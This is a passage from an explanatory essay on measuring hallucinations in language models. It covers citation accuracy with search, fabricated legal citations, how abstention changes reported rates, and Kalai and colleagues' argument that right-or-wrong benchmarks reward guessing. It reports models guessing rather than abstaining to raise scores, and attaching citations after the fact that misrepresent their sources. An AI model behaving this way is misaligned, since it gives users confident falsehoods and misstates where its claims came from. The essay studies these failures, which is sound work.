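Search reduced the average hallucination rate in both models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it, from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. HalluHard rounds both results to about 30%, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.

In two of the eight comparisons in the same table, the rate was higher with search. GPT-5.2's legal rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus 4.5's coding rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Neither rise is good evidence that search does harm. Even if every claim and response were independent, the standard errors of the two differences would be about 1.7 and 2.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce both. In the other six comparisons, the rate was between 12 and 56 points lower with search. Both models are now about a year old, and their successors may use search differently, but these results give no reason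 to expect search to raise the overall rate.

The larger question is which faults search removes. Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately for the research questions. Since a claim fails overall if it fails either check, subtracting the share of wrong citations from the overall rate gives the share of claims with a correct citation that doesn't support them:

| Research questions | Citation wrong | Citation correct, claim unsupported | Both correct |
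|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's wrong citations but barely changed the share of citations that were real and did not support the claim. Because many more of its citations were now correct, the unsupported share among claims with a correct citation still fell, from 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, it fell from 74% to 24%.

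A likely reason for the remaining errors is that a search result gives the model a paper's title and a short extract, while the details are in a PDF that the model can't open from the link. The model can then cite the right paper but has to fill in the details itself. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited encyclopedias and similar pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from citing works that are easier to read, which would suit a student but not a specialist who needs the original study.

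The judge makes mistakes, so these figures should not be read too precisely. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labeling roughly 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their labels 97.0% of the time on whether the citation was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. On support, SAFE matched them 81.8% of the time and an OpenAI model with search 84.9%, though the difference between 84.9% and 87.9% is only about four of the 120 claims. The two postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

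If 12.1% of all the judge's support decisions are wrong, the true rate of unsupported claims for Opus 4.5 with search could be anywhere from 17% to 42%, compared with the reported 29.5%. It would be 17% if every error marked a supported claim as unsupported, and 42% if every error did the reverse. The judge's errors can't account for the whole improvement from search, because the reported rate for the same model without search was 83.9%.

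### News assistants

HalluHard's questions are deliberately difficult, and most people ask chatbots easier ones. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages, using criteria that included accuracy, sourcing and whether the answer separated fact from opinion.

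They found significant sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If all four gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%.

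The 31% isn't comparable to HalluHard's 30%, because the journalists scored whole answers and could fail one for having no attribution, whereas HalluHard scores single claims that already have a citation. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since assistants that use their reporting without proper credit take readers away from them. But they know their own coverage better than an outside judge would, which helps them notice when an assistant attributes a sentence to an article that doesn't contain it.

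In a BBC test published in February 2025, 13% of the quotations that AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were either altered or absent from the article cited. Quotations are the easiest claims to check against a cited work, since the words are either there or not, so looser paraphrases probably fail more often.

Wrong citations can also accompany right answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 comparison by the marketing agency First Page Sage. The three lowest-ranked platforms in that comparison had a higher rate of citation errors than of hallucinations overall.

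### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the best-known record of citation failures outside the laboratory, because courts read them and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check them. In one case Voss describes, a court ordered two attorneys to pay more than $110,000 for briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

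Voss calls these US cases but doesn't name the tracker. The best-known one, run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions from many countries. If Voss's number comes from it, the US total is smaller.

The count has no denominator, so it is not a hallucination rate. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

- how many court documents lawyers and litigants prepare with AI
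- how often the model invents a citation in one of them
- how often the person filing it fails to notice
- how often a court or an opponent notices, and the tracker then records it

The number of court cases involving AI-invented citations depends on several factors, and only the rate at which the model invents citations is a property of the model. If people filed four times as many AI-assisted documents and courts caught twice the share of invented citations, new cases would rise eightfold with no change in the models or in how carefully people checked their documents. New cases could rise even while models improved. The total number of cases is cumulative, so it can't fall.

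The tracker's count is a minimum. It grew by about 1,400 cases in a year, or some 27 a week, even though several widely reported sanctions had already given lawyers a strong reason to check their citations. Invented citations therefore still get past professionals who face fines for missing them. Turning the count into a rate would require drawing a random sample of filings, finding out which were prepared with AI, and looking up every citation.

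The count is also likely to miss the fault that HalluHard found to be more common, which is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. An opponent can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read the judgment to find that a real case doesn't support the argument. Even then, the error looks much like the ordinary overstatement of a lawyer working without AI. If invented cases become rarer as more legal software adds search, these errors could remain just as common.

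Consultants have had the same problem. Deloitte's Australian firm refunded part of the roughly AU$440,000 price of a government review after readers found fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation in it.

### Citations attached after the fact

None of this evidence shows whether a model used the works it cited. Fan and colleagues treat a retrievable work with a matching passage as evidence that the model is drawing on it. But as the third row of the Orrock table shows, a search program looking for support after the model had written the sentence would also find a matching passage.

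*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model actually relied on the document. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from its parametric knowledge and then cites whichever retrieved document agrees. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. This is the highest figure found, not an average over current systems.

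Such tests have to change the documents, because the finished answer looks the same in both cases. One could replace 1959 with 1960 in Orrock's obituary and run the prompt again. If the model still writes 1959 and cites the obituary, the year did not come from the obituary. One could also paste the sentence about *Low Water* into an unrelated document about harbour dredging. A model that now cites the dredging document may be attaching citations to any text with similar words. This result is harder to interpret, because the altered document contains the statement and the model may have read it there.

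A reader who only wants to verify a date may not care how the model arrived at it, as long as the cited obituary gives 1959. Some developers deliberately add citations after the answer is written. Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with having the model write its answer and citations together. Adding citations afterwards covered more of the statements with competitive accuracy, while writing them together favored precision. They recommend starting with the first method in most high-stakes uses.

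Adding citations after the text is written causes problems when a claim is false. Suppose the model has learned the fan page's error and writes that Orrock was born in Glasgow. A program that then searches for support for "born in Glasgow" will find the fan page and cite it. The citation passes both of HalluHard's checks because it exists and supports the claim. A search for Orrock's birthplace before the model wrote anything would probably have also returned her record, which gives Leith, and made the conflict visible. Searching for support for a finished sentence tends to hide that conflict, and a reader who follows the link will find a page that agrees with the output.

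## Hallucination rates and unanswered questions

When a model abstains, it makes no claim to check, so the evaluator has to decide how to count the unanswered question. In tests of short factual questions, the same responses can give a hallucination rate of 16% or 80%, depending on this decision.

### Three rates from the same responses

Suppose two models receive the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 80 right and 16 wrong, and abstains on 4.

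| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 50/100 = 50% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 16/100 = 16% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 10/60 = 16.7% | 16/96 = 16.7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 10/50 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |

An evaluator could publish any of the last three rows as a hallucination rate. A company that plans to send a model thousands of questions needs the share of all questions, which predicts how many false answers it will get. A user who has just received an answer needs the share of answers given, which is one in six for both models. The share of non-correct responses describes what a model does when it doesn't answer correctly. In those cases, model A abstains four times out of five, while model B gives a wrong answer four times out of five.

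A model that learns more can also improve on one rate and get worse on another. Suppose A learns 30 of the facts it used to abstain on without making any new errors, so that it now has 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The wrong share of its answers falls from 16.7% to 11.1%, but the wrong share of its non-correct responses rises from 20% to 50% because it abstains less.

If the evaluator instead adds 100 easy questions that both models answer correctly, wrong answers fall to 6.3% of the answers A gives and 8.2% of the answers B gives, so the two models are no longer tied. Wrong answers still make up 20% of A's non-correct responses and 80% of B's. This stability is an advantage, because whoever writes the test decides how many easy questions to include.

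### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and N the number of questions, the two basic measures are c/N and c/(c + i), the share of attempted answers that are correct. The main score is their harmonic mean:

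F = 2c / (N + c + i)

Model A scores 100/160, or 62.5%, and model B scores 160/196, or 81.6%.

Under this formula, as under LongFact's F1@K, any guess raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. That threshold is 31% for A, so A would score higher by adding answers that are right only one time in three.

SimpleQA's developers also suggested a score that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and deducts points for a wrong answer. A newer test uses this kind of scoring.

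### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed unclear ones. For example, many cases deal with remoteness of damage in contract law, so the program narrowed a question asking for one to a Privy Council case from 2020. The developers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, so the resulting error rates describe performance on difficult questions rather than in everyday use.

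The models have no search tool. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and explain that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- **Correct:** 24.8
- **Partially correct:** 25, which is accurate but not precise enough
- **Incorrect:** 28.0
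- **Not attempted:** a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source

With c, p, i and a for the number of responses in each grade, in that order, the formulas are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The last row of the table above is the hallucination rate. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is 40 for model A and 64 for model B. A wrong answer lowers the index as much as a right one raises it, so guessing raises the expected index only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Partially correct answers count as neither right nor wrong, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by rounding off a number that might be wrong.

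A model that abstained on every question would score 0 on the index. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, since only three scored above zero. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The first results include a real pair much like A and B. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku more reliable than other models of similar accuracy, and it did abstain far more often than GPT-5. But the answers it gave were no more likely to be right. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

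### From 86% to 4%

Two rates from this test circulated in 2026, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis's pages support both. Its article *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (23 April 2026) reports the 86% for GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning setting. Its current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rounded 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but only at the medium setting.

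| Model and setting | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 1 | 57% | 86% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 1.1 | at most about 66% | 4% | about 1% to 4% |

The last column and two other entries follow from the formulas. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and subtracting that from its accuracy gives the 12% of questions it got wrong. These wrong answers make up about 57% of its non-correct responses, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score is not among the top three, so it can't be higher than about 64. Because the model gave so few wrong answers, its accuracy can't be much higher than that either.

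The table mixes two versions of the test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Version 1 produced an equally wide spread, however, so the new version does not explain it. A late Artificial Analysis leaderboard for version 1 gives MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, a rate of 1%. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 92%. Removing easy questions would also have had little effect, because the denominator excludes questions that a model answers correctly.

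Hallucination rates vary mainly because some models abstain more often than others. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it did not answer correctly, despite the instruction to abstain when unsure. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for 4%, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest.

A low rate does not show that a model knows much. On the current leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon also has a rate of 4%, and the next lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, another very small model. Conversely, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy when it was released, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest now. When Fable 5.2 fails to answer a question correctly, it still usually gives a wrong answer rather than no answer, but it fails on far fewer questions.

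The hallucination rate also becomes less precise as accuracy rises, because it is calculated only from the questions a model did not answer correctly. Fable 5.2 had about 630 such questions out of 3,000, so its hallucination rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for its accuracy.

Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This can penalise a strong model for learning something. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had abstained on before. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14. The net score does not have this problem and would rise by one point.

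### When the prompt changes

The Omniscience Index barely changes when the test is repeated. Across ten runs for a sample of models, Jackson and colleagues found a standard deviation below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would be half a point on the published scale. But the index can stay stable even when individual answers change. If model A were wrong on questions 1 to 10 in one run and on questions 11 to 20 in the next, all its rates would stay the same.

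Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied this effect by changing the prompt. They call it prompt multiplicity, which means that prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions. They measured it in two ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a test for which at least two of the prompts lead to different answers.
- *Self-consistency* is the probability, for a single question, that two prompts chosen at random lead to the same answer.

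They tested 16 older open models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, a program recorded the option that the model considered most probable, so the model could not abstain. These are the results for the largest model from three of the families, on three of the datasets:

| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | Ambiguity | Wiki-FACTOR: accuracy | Ambiguity | Med-HALT: accuracy | Ambiguity |
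|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 45.7% | 42.0% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 50.3% | 47.1% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.42 percentage points across prompts, yet its answer changed on 60% of the questions. Llama 3 had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on half as many questions.

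The researchers used rewording only for Wiki-FACTOR, where it changed the answers to between 37% and 47% of the questions for the largest model in each of six families. A program wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers did not check that each one kept the original meaning, so some of the changes in answers may have been appropriate. For Med-HALT, they reordered the answer options, and for TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, they reordered the example questions in the prompt.

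Ambiguity, like the labels in Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test, depends on how many prompts the researchers try. If a model gives its usual answer to a question on 95% of all possible prompts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten prompts gets a different answer. Self-consistency does not depend on the number of prompts in this way, and would be about 0.9 for this question.

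Ganesh and colleagues count a question as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. A model that switches between only two answers meets this threshold if it gives one of them for at least about 89% of the prompts. Ganesh and colleagues divide the questions into those with stable correct answers, those with stable errors, and the rest, which they call randomness even if the model answers the standard prompt correctly.

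When ambiguity is 50%, fewer than half the answers switch between true and false, because many switch from one wrong option to another. On TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, the models were typically right 25% to 30% of the time but gave stable correct answers to only 15% to 20% of the questions, so up to half of their correct answers depended on the prompt.

Stable and random errors can look identical in a single test. In one Med-HALT question about treating a pregnant woman for suspected Lyme disease, the basic Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version both chose the wrong drug. When the researchers shuffled the options, the basic model changed its answer, while the tuned model chose tetracycline every time, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would expose the basic model's error but not the tuned model's. TruthfulQA produced mostly stable errors, as one would expect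 from a test of popular myths, while Med-HALT produced far more random ones.

Hallucination detectors seem to respond more reliably to whether an answer is consistent than to whether it is correct. Ganesh and colleagues compared four detectors on the three datasets. The average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6. They conclude that detectors measure consistency, not correctness, but the 6 differences by correctness support only the weaker claim that detectors respond more reliably to consistency. The low correction rates that Kim and colleagues found for confabulations also support this weaker claim.

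Retrieval made answers more accurate overall but added a new source of variation, because the search program found different documents for different wordings of a question. Some errors that had been stable became random.

These models were all fairly weak by current standards, and multiple-choice answers are easier to score than written ones. The percentages should not be applied to current chatbots, but the method could be, and AA-Omniscience would be a good benchmark to try it on because it allows models to abstain. A model might abstain under one wording of a question and guess under another, which would change its hallucination rate even if it knew the same facts.

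### The same question on different days

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set up a project to measure this. The charity's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and assess the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. To count as consistent, a model must give materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

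The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks in 2026. Staff checked by hand the models' repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

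The more common faults were outdated information and missing qualifications. Some models described rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer can be consistent and still mislead a reader in Scotland.

Daily testing can detect changes over time, which a single run of AA-Omniscience can't, but it does not identify their cause. The developer may have updated the model, a search may have returned different pages, or the software may have sampled different words. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate random variation from changes over time. Some answers should change, for example when the government raises a benefit.

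Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Even if a model handled all of them consistently, its true failure rate on similar questions could be as high as 13%, at the 95% confidence level. Asking the same 22 questions for more weeks gives more information about those questions but little about others.

### Choosing between two models

A fair comparison of hallucination rates needs the same questions, abstention instructions, grader and denominator. The models' reasoning settings should also match, or at least be stated. The rates of 86% and 4% do not meet most of these conditions, so the difference between them does not measure how much models improved between April and November. Comparing either rate with HalluHard's would be even less fair, because HalluHard counts claims with citations rather than questions.

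Two models are easiest to compare when one has both more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same setting, and that its hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. This rate is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers, and GPT-6 Astra had fewer non-correct responses, so it gave at least 45% fewer wrong answers. It therefore did better on this test whichever denominator is used.

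If one model gives both more right answers and more wrong answers than another, the choice between them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. Over the 100 questions, model A scores 50 − 10k and model B scores 80 − 16k. These scores are equal when k = 5, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

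Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate isn't enough to choose between it and Claude Fable 5.2 without knowing Gemini's accuracy. Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, so it is better when k = 1. The same calculation at k = 5 gives Fable 5.2 a value of 19 points, from 79 right and 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60 right, a 4% hallucination rate means 1.6 wrong answers and a value of 52 points. If it gets only 20 right, the same rate means 3.2 wrong answers and a value of 4 points.

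## The statistical argument that models will guess

Models differ widely in how often they abstain, but most still give many wrong answers to questions they could have declined. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because pretraining produces models that guess and the most influential tests then reward guessing. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), contains a fuller derivation.

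In this argument, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, but the mathematics works for any set of errors that an evaluator fixes in advance. The training data is assumed to contain no errors, because the aim is to show that a model would make errors even without false text to repeat. False text in the training data would add further mistakes.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The argument compares generating text with an easier task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. It uses these symbols:

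- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training texts come from. It gives errors a probability of zero.
- p̂ is the pretrained model, and p̂(x) is the probability that it generates the text x.
- err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors.

In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier receives one text at a time and labels it valid or an error. Half the texts come from p, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier if a program labels x valid whenever p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|. The share of texts that this classifier labels wrongly is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

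err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold of 1/|E|, then δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and p assign to T.

For questions, |V| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong responses. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

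Suppose a model has learned the birthdays needed to answer 80% of the questions it receives, and the rest are not in its training data. For someone whose birthday is missing, such as Nell Orrock, the invented clarinettist, the data doesn't favour any date, so the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date for her an error, including the right one.

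The proof considers the two mistakes that a classifier can make. One is to label a wrong date valid, which it does only when the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. That date makes up only 1/728 of the test texts for that person, half that threshold, so the model generates the error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The classifier can also label a correct date as an error, as it does for Orrock. Correct dates for unknown people make up 20% of the responses in p, but only 10% of the test texts, because half the test comes from p. If δ is zero, the model also places 20% of its probability on responses below the threshold. Very little of this can be on valid responses, since there are at most two per question and each has a probability of at most 1/364. At least 19.5% must therefore be on wrong dates.

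The table shows how the result depends on what the model does with the unknown 20%, assuming that the training data contains no abstentions:

| Response to the unknown 20% | err_iiv | δ | Lower limit on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spreads its probability evenly over the dates | 10% | 0% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| always answers "10 September" | 10% | 19.9% | none | 19.9% |
| always abstains | 10% | 20% | none | 0% |
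| somehow gives the right date | 0% | 0% | none | 0% |

The inequality holds in every row, but it guarantees errors only in the first, where the model is calibrated and lacks the facts. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make similar checks with a perfect model and one that always outputs "I don't know". A program that only repeated training texts at random would also avoid errors, but its δ would be 20% because it would never generate the 20% of p that it had not seen.

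### Why pretraining leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The δ in the theorem is a weaker requirement than this because it compares total probabilities at a single threshold. A model that has learned nothing can meet it, for example by giving every plausible text the same probability.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 70%, but they make up 80% of the training distribution. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities so the total is still 1, would lower the training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this adjustment. If the slope is not zero, the loss is not at a minimum, and a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should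 learn it. The same property of the loss explains the earlier example, in which a model learns to add a year of death as often as its references do.

On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out that this test measures the probabilities of four given options, not whether a model is calibrated over the facts it generates in free text. Calibration in free text is much harder to check because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

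Calibration also differs from truthfulness. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong and the largest possible error if they are all correct. Kalai and colleagues therefore advise against using calibration error as a hallucination rate.

The argument doesn't depend on a model producing one token at a time. Kalai and Vempala point out that any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token probabilities, so predicting tokens in order is not a statistical cause of error. They are replying to a common explanation for hallucination, that a model commits itself to an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then has to finish the sentence. Predicting tokens in order may still cause errors for computational reasons, if a model can't work out in advance which openings it will be able to complete.

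### Facts seen once

A developer can estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, even without being able to list them, by counting the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are the only one for the person concerned. Removing one mention at random would then have a 20% chance of removing that person's birthday from the data entirely. A new mention from the same distribution is almost equivalent to the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it gives a birthday the model has never seen.

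Kalai and colleagues call the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question the singleton rate, sr. If N is the number of training examples and m the smallest number of wrong answers to a question, then with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With the birthday figures above and δ = 0, the lower limit is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues round this kind of result to the rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule needs a lot of data, because with only a million examples the third term is 11.8% and the lower limit falls to about 8%.

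The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that if birthdays are random and a model has never seen Orrock's, nothing in its weights depends on her date. The date might as well have been drawn after training ended, so no training method can prepare the model for it. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the writers of the training data do and otherwise picks a date at random. With the figures above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

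The rule uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many facts do not appear at all. A model can still get the facts that appear once right, and the model in the supplement memorises all of them. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 80 million mentions concerned one million celebrities, about 95% of the people in the data would have their birthday mentioned once, but the limit would still be based on 20%. The resulting error rate applies when questions ask about each person in proportion to how often the training data mentions them. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors, as in the biography tests.

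Adding abstentions to the training data does not stop a model from guessing. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as writers do, but writers abstain based on what they know, which may differ from what the model knows. For example, a biographer has no reason to write "I don't know" about a date printed on the subject's birth certificate, even if the model lacks that date.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result that did not include questions or abstentions. Their example is a post reporting that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts it generates. Predicting likely words makes these invented posts plausible, just as it makes a phone keyboard useful when it suggests "sandwich"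 after "tuna".

### Errors with other causes

Spelling follows patterns, and the training data repeats the capitals of countries many times, so the singleton rate gives no reason to expect errors in either, and models rarely make them. But invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations, even though the same reasoning predicts that they should be rare, since a paper's title usually appears on its author's web page, in databases and in other papers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but it means that facts seen once can't explain all hallucinations.

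Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause in this case is a poor model, one that represents the information badly even though it was in the training data. An extreme example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its only input is "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in each. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much data it has.

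Counting letters is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The two models' training data was probably similar, so the difference seems to come from how they handle the task.

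The 2025 preprint lists other causes. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, take too much computation to answer. Others are unlike anything in the training data, and some training texts are false.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucinations. The second half of the argument explains why some remain. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever q is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "September 10" when asked for a birthday it doesn't know. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and over thousands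 of questions such guesses raise the model's score.

This also holds for models with search, because a guess still costs nothing when the search finds no answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with hallucinations. They chose the benchmarks for their prominence in mid-2025, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for all benchmarks. Some prominent evaluations, including Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, now count errors separately.

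Two OpenAI models show the effect of this marking on SimpleQA:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that only right answers earn credit and told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave under the ordinary prompt, so it had been abstaining on questions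 it was more likely to get wrong.

### Penalties and open-rubric tests

The classic way to discourage guessing is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

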